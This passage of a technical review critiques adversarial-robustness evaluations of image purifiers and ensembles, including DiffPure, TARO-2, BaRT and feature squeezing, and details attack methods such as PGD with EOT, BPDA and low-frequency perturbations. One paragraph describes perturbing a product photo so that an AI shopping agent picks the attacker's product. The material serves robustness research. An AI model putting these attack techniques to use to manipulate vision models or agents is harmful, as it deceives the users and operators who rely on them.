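where p(x̂) measures how common x̂ is among natural images and α(t\*) is the noise setting from DiffPure's first step. The exponential favours outputs close to the input. An unnatural image has a p close to zero, so the purifier should almost never produce it, however the attacker chooses x.

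The formula assumes that the purifier uses the true score, but in practice a neural network estimates it, and such networks have errors that an attacker can exploit. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack that uses gradients through the whole purifier acts on every denoising step. The attacker can push each step towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong by choosing the input, without changing the network's weights. On this view, the attack mainly targets the denoising network rather than the classifier.

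The proof is close to a restatement of the chain rule. It shows how the attacker can influence the output but doesn't bound how far the output can move, so it can't be used to predict the robust accuracy of any particular purifier. An attack also doesn't need errors in the score, because the classifier misclassifies some natural images, and changing x changes which natural images are likely outputs.

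If the theory is right that ordinary gradients already steer the purifier, attacks designed for diffusion models should do little better than ordinary ones. Under a majority vote on DiffPure, neither DiffAttack nor DiffHammer did noticeably better than the ordinary attack. DiffHammer did clearly worse on GDMP, and DiffAttack did worse in an ImageNet test, leaving 42.2% accuracy compared with 32.8% for the ordinary attack.

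The worst-case results fit less well. DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, 7 points below the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to random variation, but a gap of 18 images out of 256 is fairly large to be chance. More likely, DiffHammer concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool, which helps when the attacker needs only one error but can hurt when most of the copies must fail.

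### Low-frequency perturbations

DiffPure's 39% under a majority vote suggested that random noise still offers some protection against perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that such perturbations often change a pixel sharply relative to its neighbours, and that the purifier's noise easily drowns out these changes. Smooth changes across many pixels should survive better, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for fine patterns and coarse content.

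They built a low-frequency attack by adapting UnMarker, a method for removing hidden watermarks from images. The attack uses filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but the attacker learns separate weights for every pixel and can change the picture most where people are least likely to notice. The attacker first adds a direct perturbation δ, so the result is not limited to averages of existing colours, and then applies several filters of different shapes in sequence.

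In place of a norm, the attack limits LPIPS, a distance based on the features that a trained image network computes for two pictures. Let x′ be the image after the perturbation and the filters, F the defended model, and ℓ a loss that is low when the model is wrong. The attacker looks for the filter weights and the δ that minimise

ℓ(F(x′), y) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 )

The second term is zero while the image stays within the limit, so the attacker can optimize the first term alone. If the image exceeds the limit, the second term pulls it back, and the attack discards any result still above 0.05.

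Majority voting gave almost no protection against this attack. DiffPure kept 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy with two CIFAR-10 classifiers, even with 128 copies per vote, and 0% with three ImageNet classifiers. GDMP kept at most 0.39% on either dataset. DiffPure kept 0.78% with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

These figures are not directly comparable with those at 8/255, because a smooth change can alter colours by much more than 8 levels and still have a low LPIPS. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 limit from earlier work on image manipulation and left it to others to repeat the test with different perceptual measures.

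Wang and colleagues provide an indirect check on how much the looser limit contributes. They ran a version of the attack with an LPIPS limit of 0.0258, the LPIPS distance of their own PGD attack at 4/255. This version fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of images, compared with 63.6% for PGD. Both attacks went through a different purifier instead of DiffPure, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the looser limit probably explains part of the near-total success.

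### Weaknesses that purifiers share

In that study, from July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attack computed through one purifier also works on others. They used a DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps, which takes little compute to differentiate. They ran PGD through it for 40 steps with five random draws per step, then submitted the images to other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier. The attacker therefore knew the classifier but had no access to the target purifier.

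The table gives attack success rates on 500 ImageNet-style images at 4/255, so higher numbers are worse for the defender. SSNI is the purifier that sets its noise for each image.

| Target | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
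| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Some of these errors would have happened without an attack. DiffPure, for instance, caused mistakes on about 5% of the unattacked images. But that is far too few to explain the increase from 6.0% to 63.6%. At 8/255, the same attack succeeded against DiffPure 97.8% of the time.

An attack computed through a simple blur, by contrast, fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images, so sharing a classifier is not enough for an attack to carry over. Wang and colleagues propose that purifiers leave overlapping parts of an image open to attack, and that stronger purifiers leave fewer. They added random patterns to images and recorded where each purifier's output still changed. The resulting maps were similar for every pair of purifiers, though random patterns are only a rough guide to deliberate attacks. A simpler explanation may be that a perturbation has to be fairly coarse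 to get through a diffusion purifier, and blurring and JPEG compression also preserve coarse changes.

BPDA did reasonably well against blurring and poorly against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing each purifier's input with its output. Blurring and compression return almost the same picture, but diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even a clean one, so the identity function that BPDA substitutes for the purifier is a poor approximation of them.

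BPDA needs an accurate derivative, but the purified image doesn't have to resemble the input. A purifier that added one fixed pattern to every image would change the picture, yet its derivative would be exactly that of the identity function. Diffusion purifiers probably hurt BPDA because they shrink some changes much more than others. BPDA treats all changes alike, so it uses part of its perturbation budget on patterns that the purifier will remove.

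### The purifiers of 2026

Several purifiers published in 2026 have much higher reported robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their evaluations used different gradients and readouts, so the figures should not be ranked against each other.

| Purifier | Gradients used in the attack | Readout | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurSAMERE | BPDA with the identity function | One run, always the same | 69.1% |
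| RAMRM-Pure | Described as exact | Apparently one run | 62.1% |
| TARO-2 | One-step approximation | 20 purified copies | 88.3% |
| TARO-2 | Full, with AutoAttack | Number of copies not given | 71.1% |
| TARO-2-AA | One-step approximation | 20 purified copies | 86.9% |
| TARO-2-AA | Full, with AutoAttack | Number of copies not given | 87.5% |

Hoang and colleagues measured the accuracy of PurSAMERE, the deterministic purifier, at 84.17% against a grey-box attacker and 69.08% against a white-box one. Increasing the white-box attack from 20 steps to 200 barely changed the result, which was 67.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. This suggests that the attack had converged. However, every white-box test of PurSAMERE used BPDA, which approximates gradients, and more steps don't correct a bad approximation.

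There is a specific reason to distrust BPDA here. PurSAMERE searches for a better image by repeatedly following a gradient. In its simplest form, one step of such a search and its derivative are

z_{t+1} = z_t − η · ∇R(z_t), with derivative I − η · ∇²R(z_t)

where R is the quantity the purifier tries to lower, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. All the information about how the purifier treats different perturbations is in the second term. BPDA with the identity function drops that term at every step. So does ordinary software that treats the inner gradient as a constant, which is the default in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. An evaluator can therefore believe that an attack uses full gradients when it is really BPDA.

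In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier that runs a similar search guided by the image model CLIP. The original evaluation reported 91.1% and 88.0% accuracy for CLIPure's two versions under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the missing term restored, both fell to 0%. PurSAMERE uses a more elaborate search and might do better, but CLIPure's drop makes PurSAMERE's 69% hard to rely on.

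*RAMRM-Pure* has a related problem. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed in *AMRM-Pure* that adversarial perturbations make it harder for a model to fill in hidden patches of an image. Their purifier adjusts the input until the model can fill in the patches more accurately, and RAMRM-Pure adds a classification loss to the training. The best variant kept 62.13% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, and 75.83% under AutoAttack. They average their results over five random seeds and do not describe a vote.

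Dou and colleagues say they computed exact gradients, but their purifier, like PGD, updates the image using only the sign of each gradient entry. The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the second term in the formula vanishes even when the software works correctly. Apart from the limits on pixel values, the exact derivative of each step is then the identity, and the attacker learns nothing about how the purifier responds to a perturbation. A stronger test would apply BPDA to the sign function alone, replacing it with a smooth function on the backward pass and keeping the rest of the purifier's gradient.

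TARO-2 also searches for a better image. At each step, it adds noise to the current image at a low and a high level and denoises both copies. The high-noise copy gives a coarse estimate u_c, in which less of the perturbation survives, and the low-noise copy gives a fine estimate u_f with more detail. The purifier then moves the image towards

u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c), with γ = 1.4

A γ above 1 exaggerates the detail that the coarse estimate lost. TARO-2-AA adds a second network, trained on adversarial perturbations, that estimates how much the difference between the input and the purified image resembles an attack.

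Wesego and Rooshenas obtained their main accuracy figure for TARO-2, 88.27%, by approximating the gradient of the whole search with that of a single step. When they differentiated through the full search, accuracy fell to 71.09% on 128 images. Score-Opt-O, an older search-based purifier that uses one noise level at a time, scored 74.22% in the same test, so TARO-2's apparent advantage over it disappeared.

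The ℓ2 results already gave reason for doubt. With the one-step approximation, TARO-2 kept 88% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 69% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. DiffPure showed the opposite pattern in Lee and Kim's tests, with 47% for ℓ∞ and 79% for ℓ2. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are harder for TARO-2 to remove because they are smoother and more spread out. But an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is well within the ℓ∞ budget. If the successful perturbations were that spread out, a good ℓ∞ attack should have found them too.

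TARO-2-AA has held up better, with 86.91% accuracy under the one-step approximation and 87.50% with full gradients. But the full-gradient test used AutoAttack on only 128 images and may be less strict than it appears. Score-Opt-O scored 74.22% in that test but 64.96% under PGD with EOT in the results that Wesego and Rooshenas list for comparison. They do not report TARO-2-AA's accuracy under PGD with full gradients.

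TARO-2-AA is also the only version that Wesego and Rooshenas tested against the low-frequency attack. It kept 90.1% accuracy over three trials of 64 images, while a version of DiffPure fell to 0%. Low-frequency images made for that version of DiffPure left TARO-2-AA with 94.7%, so attacking TARO-2-AA directly lowered its accuracy by less than 5 points more. Either a robust purifier or an attack with poor gradients would produce this result, and they do not specify whether the attack differentiated through the full search. Running the attack with full gradients on several hundred images would help to show which explanation is right.

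## Ways of combining preprocessing steps

Because single preprocessing steps are weak defenses, many designers combine several. They can apply the steps in sequence, run them in parallel and take a vote, or compare their results to detect an attack.

| Structure | What each step receives | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The previous step's output | One image, which the classifier labels | Running times add up, and each step may lose detail |
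| Parallel copies with a vote | The original image | One label, chosen from N predictions | N runs of a classifier, and often N separate classifiers |
| Comparison | The original image | A label or an alarm | One extra run per copy, and false alarms |

A vote returns the most common label among f_1(t_1(x)), …, f_N(t_N(x)), where t_i is the transformation that makes copy i and f_i is the classifier applied to it. A comparison, as in the well-known feature squeezing defense, flags the input if the predictions for the original and the copies differ by more than a threshold. If three comparisons each independently flag 2% of clean images, the system flags about 6%, and someone has to decide what to do with those images.

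Some designs mix the structures. BaRT applies a random sequence of transformations, and a multi-resolution ensemble combines predictions made at several image sizes.

### The case for combining

Suppose three steps each let through 30% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.3³ = 2.7% of attacks get through all three. But if the same 30% get through every step, perhaps because their perturbations are coarse, the second and third steps stop no additional attacks.

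Real preprocessing steps can come fairly close to independence when the attacker ignores them. In *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) put a super-resolution network in front of DiffPure. The network enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail, and the defense then shrinks the result to the image's original size. They attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with PGD at 4/255 and tested each combination on the perturbed images.

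| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost to the attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0% | 100% | about 0 |
| Super-resolution | 73.7% | 30.7% | 58% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion | 74.5% | 38.4% | 49% | 1.08 |
| Both | 74.0% | 49.9% | 33% | 1.09 |

If the two steps failed independently, the attack would get through both about 58% × 49% = 28% of the time, and the measured figure is 33%. Repeating one step works less well. When Park and colleagues applied super-resolution up to three times without diffusion, robust accuracy levelled off while clean accuracy kept falling.

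### Searching for one perturbation that passes every step

The multiplication only describes perturbations chosen without regard to the steps. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) calls these "oblivious" adversarial examples, and calls those made against the whole system "full" ones. A white-box attacker makes full ones. For a sequence, this means running PGD on the defended model F as usual. For a vote, the attacker can look for the δ within the budget that maximises the average loss

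(1/N) Σ_i L( f_i(t_i(x + δ)), y )

Oblivious perturbations succeed 2.7% of the time, but an attacker needs only one success. Suppose each candidate perturbation for an image has an independent 2.7% chance of passing all three steps. An attacker who can test candidates on a copy of the defense would find a successful one within 100 random guesses about 94% of the time. Following the gradient is usually far more efficient than guessing.

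The earlier linear example shows why even unrelated classifiers can share an adversarial example. Take three classifiers whose weights are independent random choices of +1 and −1. A perturbation of 8/255 made for the first lowers its score by 96 and, on average, doesn't change the other two scores. The classifiers therefore appear to fail independently. But the attacker can instead move each colour value against the majority of its three weights. Any one classifier's weight agrees with the majority three-quarters of the time, so every score falls by

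(3/4 − 1/4) × 96 = 48

This is three times the normal variation between images. With 22 such classifiers, the same method lowers each score by about 16. If the defense takes a majority vote, the attacker can target just 12 of them and lower those scores by about 22. Combining classifiers therefore makes the attack harder here, but the attack's effect on each classifier shrinks only with the square root of their number, while the defender's computation grows in direct proportion to it.

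Real purifiers are much less independent than this. Wang and colleagues computed an attack through a three-step DDIM purifier, and it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against eight other purifiers. The average perturbation fooled 4.1 of the five purifiers in the earlier table, so at least three of the five gave a wrong answer on at least 71% of the images. All five shared a classifier that the attacker knew, so a vote among separately trained classifiers might do better. Wang and colleagues also warn that switching randomly between purifiers may not help if they share weaknesses.

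An attacker can prepare for preprocessing steps without knowing which ones the defender uses. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, studied an AI agent that looks at a web page and chooses a product. They optimised changes to one product photo to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, with a budget of 64/255, large enough to see. The agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages. When they halved the photo's size, compressed it and enlarged it again, the attack still worked on 31.

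Divide-and-Conquer, the diffusion purifier that varies its noise between regions, was a much better defense against these perturbations, with 85.0% accuracy. But the perturbations were designed to survive common image operations, not this purifier. When Lin and colleagues optimised perturbations through the purifier, accuracy fell to 57.5%, which they regard as an upper bound.

### Order, clean cost and running time

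The order of the steps matters most when they do different jobs. If a blur comes before super-resolution, the blur removes fine detail, including much of the perturbation, and super-resolution then generates new detail. In the reverse order, the blur would remove the new detail too. Order can change how much of a perturbation survives, but it does not stop an attacker from differentiating through the steps, because the chain rule applies in any order.

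Losses in clean accuracy can add up. If each of three steps independently loses 3% of the correct answers, about 91% remain. The losses can also overlap or partly cancel. In the tests by Park and colleagues, super-resolution lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and diffusion by 1.6, but the two together lowered it by only 2.1.

Resizing an image for a purifier can lower clean accuracy more than the purifier does. Diffusion purifiers often shrink the input to 256 × 256 pixels because their networks were trained at that size. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on questions about text in photographs. With the resize, Divide-and-Conquer lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. When they instead purified the photograph in overlapping tiles at full resolution, clean accuracy fell by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 draws and by 10.8 with an average over four. The resized version used a vote over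 eight draws, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the gap must come from the resize.

When steps run in sequence, the slowest one usually determines the running time. Super-resolution takes about 1% of the total in the design by Park and colleagues, so adding it barely slows the defense. Voting adds more time. One draw of the tiled purifier took 1.41 seconds on a text photograph, so 20 draws would take about 28 seconds if run one after another. The original 200-step version took 63.7 seconds per draw and reduced performance on clean images by about the same amount under the same readout.

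### Athena

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020, *Athena*) knew that attackers had broken small combinations of weak defenses, but hoped that a large and varied one would do better. They trained 22 classifiers for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and 72 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each classifier saw images altered in one way, such as by rotation, compression, denoising or reducing the number of colours. The system combined their answers by a majority vote, a vote over each classifier's top two labels, or an average of their scores. The baseline was one classifier chosen at random.

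Combining the classifiers' answers helped against static attackers. Under one attack on CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen classifier was wrong on 52.3% of images, while averaging the answers of all 22 reduced this to 34.6%. Ensembles with mixed transformations also made at least 20% fewer errors on CIFAR-100 than those using only rotations or only shifts.

For their main white-box test, Meng and colleagues used a greedy attack on the majority vote:

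1. Choose a classifier that still gets the image right.
2. Add a single gradient step of size 0.01 against that classifier.
3. Check which other classifiers the new image fools.
4. Repeat until enough classifiers are wrong or the image has changed too much.

They measured the change as Guo and colleagues did, relative to the ℓ2 norm of the image. On a plain mid-grey image, changing every value by 8/255 is a change of about 0.06. With a limit of 0.05, the attack fooled the vote on 7.4% of images. With a limit of 0.275, it succeeded on 71.8% and fooled an average of 18 of the 22 classifiers, but the changes were easy to see.

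The 7.4% is weak evidence of robustness because each attack step targets one classifier and ignores its effect on the others. A later step can undo the progress of an earlier one while still using up the perturbation budget. PGD on the average loss across the classifiers would be a better test.

Meng and colleagues ran a second attack that averaged over the classifiers. Errors rose as the attacker knew more of the classifiers, even though the perturbations were no larger. But the researchers also required the perturbation to still work after random rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to a quarter of the image. An attacker who knows Athena's transformations does not need this, so the requirement probably weakened the attack.

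The defender needs about 22 times the memory of a single classifier, although the running time can stay close to that of the slowest member if all members run in parallel. Meng and colleagues also count the attack's longer running time as a benefit. The strongest greedy attack took 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model, but half a minute would deter few determined attackers. Meng and colleagues also added a detector that caught 89.8% of the white-box examples on MNIST, but the attack was not designed to evade it.

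### Super-resolution followed by diffusion

A perturbation that barely changes an image's pixels can greatly change the features a network computes from them. Park and colleagues measured these changes at several layers of VGG-19, an image network. Super-resolution brought the early layers' features closer to their values on the clean image than diffusion did, but diffusion was the more effective purifier overall. They therefore put super-resolution first, so the diffusion model starts from a less damaged image.

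They tested this order with two purifiers, DiffPure and Score-Opt-O, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Dataset | Purifier | Robust accuracy alone | With super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 70.6% | 87.1% |
| AutoAttack | ImageNet | DiffPure | 40.9% | 52.9% |
| DiffAttack | CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 45.3% | 59.5% |
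| DiffAttack | ImageNet | DiffPure | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| PGD with EOT | CIFAR-10 | Score-Opt-O | 59.4% | 60.8% |

The gain nearly disappears under PGD with EOT, the attack that Lee and Kim recommend for diffusion purifiers. The robustness tests used 512 images, so a difference of 1.4 points is about seven images and could easily be chance. However, that row uses a different purifier, and super-resolution may help DiffPure more.

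The largest gain is the least convincing, because adding super-resolution may have made the attack's gradients worse instead of making the defense better. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack was stronger than BPDA against DiffPure alone, but weaker than BPDA when super-resolution was applied before it. An attack with good gradients should not do worse than one that relies on an approximation. Park and colleagues took their AutoAttack code from DiffPure's, and Lee and Kim had found that the adjoint gradients in DiffPure's original evaluation were poor.

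In the supplement to *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, Park and colleagues also offer a proof that super-resolution moves a damaged image close to the set of natural images. The proof assumes an ideal network that leaves clean images unchanged and whose derivative removes every unnatural change, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. Whether a real super-resolution network behaves this way under attack needs to be tested.

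Such tests are slow. With a large classifier, one step of PGD with EOT through super-resolution and DiffPure took about 32 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so a 200-step attack would take about 1.8 hours per image.

### Anti-aliasing, super-resolution and blocked gradients

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a blur before a different kind of super-resolution. On ImageNet, its "anti-aliasing" filter replaces each colour value with the average of its 14 neighbours in a block of 3 × 5 pixels. The defense converts the result to an ordinary RGB image, and a diffusion model called ResShift then restores detail in 15 steps. ResShift uses the blurred image as a guide throughout, so any perturbation that survives the blur can influence every step.

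The design is fast, taking 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 13.3 for DiffPure, and its reported accuracy is high. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 55.9% with the filter alone, 41.2% with super-resolution alone and 67.6% with both. The combination's clean accuracy was 75.3%. Putting the filter in front of DiffPure raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 43.9% to 65.3%. On CIFAR-10, the full design's accuracy was 82.0% under AutoAttack, 81.2% under BPDA and 80.9% under PGD with EOT.

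Dai and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to in-place operations in the filter, which they say block the attacker's gradients. An in-place operation overwrites the image in memory instead of storing the result separately, which can prevent software such as PyTorch from tracing how the output depends on the input. In their white-box tests, they therefore computed gradients only through the diffusion part, not the filter.

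But the blocked gradient is a property of the code and not of the defense. Anyone can write the same filter without in-place operations and get identical images with a working gradient. The mathematics is also simple. The filter is a fixed average, so if A is the matrix that performs it,

∇ₓ L = Aᵀ · ∇_z L, where z = A·x

Away from the borders, the gradient for each input value is the average of the gradients at the same 14 neighbours, so the attacker doesn't need automatic differentiation for this step.

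The results suggest that the attacks were weak. An undefended ResNet-50 has 0% accuracy at 4/255, so it is hard to believe that a fixed blur could raise this to 56% at 8/255 if the attacker accounts for the blur. The full design kept 66.9% accuracy at 4/255 under PGD with EOT and 67.6% at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Although the attacks differ, doubling the budget should normally lower accuracy considerably.

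The ablation also supports this. If clean accuracy is also roughly 75.3% with each step alone, about 26% of attacks got past the filter and 45% got past super-resolution. If the two steps fail independently, their combined robust accuracy should be 66.5%, close to the measured 67.6%. Such a match is expected when the attacker chooses perturbations without regard to the steps, but it could be a coincidence.

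A fairly simple test could separate real robustness from a blocked gradient:

1. Rewrite the filter as an ordinary convolution and check that its outputs match the original's.
2. Use BPDA only for the rounding to whole colour levels, and differentiate through the filter, all 15 diffusion steps and the classifier.
3. Run PGD with EOT, adding steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling.
4. Run the final images through the original code, in-place operations included.

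The last step matters because the original and the rewritten version compute the same function, so an adversarial example for one should also fool the other. If accuracy fell sharply, that would mean the blocked gradient had kept attacks from finding adversarial examples that already existed. If accuracy stayed near 67%, and the attack also passed the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues, we would have much better evidence that the blur and super-resolution protect the classifier.

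## Combined defenses against attackers who know them

Researchers have tested several combined defenses this way. The three best-documented cases are a group of detectors and ensembles from 2017, a barrage of random image transformations from 2019, and a multi-resolution ensemble from 2024. All looked strong in their designers' own evaluations.

### Feature squeezing

He and colleagues set out to learn whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one. Instead of fixing a budget and measuring robust accuracy, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would work, by minimising

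‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(F(x′), y)

where J is a penalty that stays high until the attack succeeds and c sets the weight of success against size. They drew 100 test images from each dataset, dropped the ones the classifier already got wrong, and recorded the average ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations, which they call distortion. A useful defense should force the attacker to use more of it.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed with a median filter. For each pair of versions, it adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities, giving a sum between 0 and 2. If the largest sum exceeds a threshold, the system flags the image as attacked. The designers expected the two squeezing methods to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing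 removes large changes to a few. Against static attackers, their detector was right 99.74% of the time on an even mix of clean and attacked images.

He and colleagues first attacked each part separately. The median filter was easy to include in the model. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, and BPDA did not exist yet, so they ran an ordinary attack and checked after every step whether the colour-reduced image also fooled the classifier. They restarted this attack many times from random points. For the full detector, they followed gradients through the original and smoothed versions together, and used the colour-reduced version only to check whether the detector raised an alarm at its threshold of 0.3076.

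The attack succeeded on every image in each of these tests, so only the distortion differs.

| Defense | Distortion on MNIST | Distortion on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with the alarm | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Colour reduction provided nearly all the protection. The median filter added little on MNIST and nothing on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, defeating the full detector required 23% more distortion than defeating colour reduction alone. However, MNIST is unusually well suited to squeezing because its digits are almost purely black and white.

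In the CIFAR-10 column, the full detector took less distortion to beat than colour reduction, which is only one part of it. This can hardly be a real property of the defense. An image that gets a confident wrong label and raises no alarm must also get a wrong label in its 3-bit version, so almost anything that beats the detector also beats colour reduction. More likely, the attack on colour reduction was inefficient because its gradients ignored the rounding. In that case, 0.945 is too high, and the true figure for colour reduction is probably no more than about 0.6.

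Even so, 0.601 is 2.8 times the distortion needed to fool the undefended classifier, and slightly above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Feature squeezing might therefore have shown some robust accuracy in a test at that fixed budget. The alarm was useless, though, because the attacked images looked less suspicious than the clean originals, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

### Specialists and joined detectors

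The second defense that He and colleagues attacked, specialists+1, uses 21 classifiers for MNIST. One generalist handles all ten digits. Each digit also has two specialists, one covering the digits that attacks tend to confuse it with and one covering the rest. If the generalist and every specialist that covers the generalist's answer agree, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages all 21, which should give a low confidence that marks the image as suspicious.

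Each pair of specialists divides the ten digits between them, so ten specialists cover each digit. To produce a chosen wrong answer with high confidence, an attacker must fool those ten and the generalist at once. He and colleagues did this by minimising the sum of the penalties for all 11 classifiers. They accepted only results with a confidence above 0.9997, the average for clean images.

They succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for attacking a single classifier at a similar confidence. Fooling 11 networks therefore required only 6% more distortion than fooling one, which suggests that the networks' weaknesses overlapped almost completely.

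The parts of those two defenses were designed to work together. For a third test, He and colleagues combined three detectors from separate research groups into a defense that flagged an image as attacked if any of them did. Gong's detector is a classifier trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. Metzen's does the same using the inner layers of the main network. Feinman's measures how typical the values in the last hidden layer are for clean images. None of these detectors changes the image, so they are not preprocessing, but the same question about combining defenses applies.

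The attack turned the alarm into one more class. Let F(x)_i be the classifier's score for class i, and let D(x) be the highest of the three detector scores, which is positive when there is an alarm. The score of the extra class is

(D(x) + 1) · max_i F(x)_i

If the top ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra class scores 12, so the enlarged classifier predicts it. With D at −0.2, the extra class scores only 8 and the prediction is the top ordinary class. The attacker can then run a standard attack on this enlarged classifier and aim for any wrong class except the extra one.

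On CIFAR-10, the distortion an attack needed rose 60%, from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but He and colleagues report that this is barely more than the strongest single detector required. They also tested how well attacks on one detector worked on the others. Images made to evade only Gong's detector evaded Metzen's 43% of the time and Feinman's 96% of the time, so at least 39% of them must have evaded all three.

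### BaRT

These combinations had few parts and no randomness. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, expected a much larger, random combination to fare better. Their defense, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour shifts, contrast changes and several kinds of denoising. For each image, it applies a random subset of them in a random order with random settings.

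NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, which proposes the combined defense, reports defeating every transformation on its own with 100% reliability. It then attacks the combination on ImageNet with PGD, using EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to handle the transformations.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct label in the top five, under attack |
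|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| BaRT with 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| BaRT with 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The often-quoted 24-fold improvement is 36% divided by the 1.5% of the adversarially trained network. Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations.

The designers also found that, with ten transformations, the attack's gradients at successive PGD steps were almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.016, compared with 0.283 for the plain network. They concluded that no single perturbation could satisfy so many random combinations. But gradients that consist mostly of noise or approximation error would produce the same pattern, so this finding is just as compatible with a failed attack. A comparison with black-box attacks might have helped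 settle this, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original evaluation included none.

The approximation was questionable because the designers trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, even those with a usable gradient, and differentiated through the imitation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how much the approximation mattered. The original code and weights were not public, so they rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD with EOT at a budget of 16/255.

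| Gradients used in the attack | Nearly full BaRT (26 transformations) | Differentiable transformations only (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

Using the trained imitations in the attack worked worse than ignoring the transformations on the backward pass. One reason is that each output pixel of the imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, whereas a crop or zoom can move content much further across a 224-pixel image. The designers had also trained the imitations on unaltered photographs, but during the attack the imitations received images that earlier transformations had changed. Because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives, one bad imitation can spoil the gradient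 for the whole sequence. This is more likely in a long sequence, so the reported robustness could grow with the number of transformations even if the defense did not get stronger.

The last column also suggests that non-differentiable steps contributed little to BaRT's robustness. Under the best attack in each case, BaRT kept about the same accuracy with and without them.

### A stronger attack on random transformations

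BaRT's weakness might have come from poorly chosen settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the best version they could. They started with 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and ran an automated search for the probability and strength for each transformation that gave the highest robust accuracy. The defense averages the class probabilities over several random draws and returns the top class.

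This version kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under ordinary PGD with EOT, even when the attack used exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues traced the attack's weakness to noisy gradients and made three changes.

The most instructive concerns the loss. EOT computes the cross-entropy separately for each draw and then averages. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A draw in which the model is 99% sure of the right answer therefore gets a weight of 0.01, and a draw in which it is only 10% sure gets 0.90. The attack spends most of its effort on draws that it has already won. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the raw scores F over the draws and maximised

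max_{j≠y} F_j − F_y

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. Every draw now has the same weight.

They also borrowed a method for making adversarial examples transfer between networks, since a random defense is in effect a huge collection of networks that share their weights. It reduces the gradient through the network's main layers relative to the gradient through the shortcuts around them. Finally, they replaced plain PGD updates with an optimiser called AggMo, which keeps several running averages of past gradients so that noise from individual steps cancels out.

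| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
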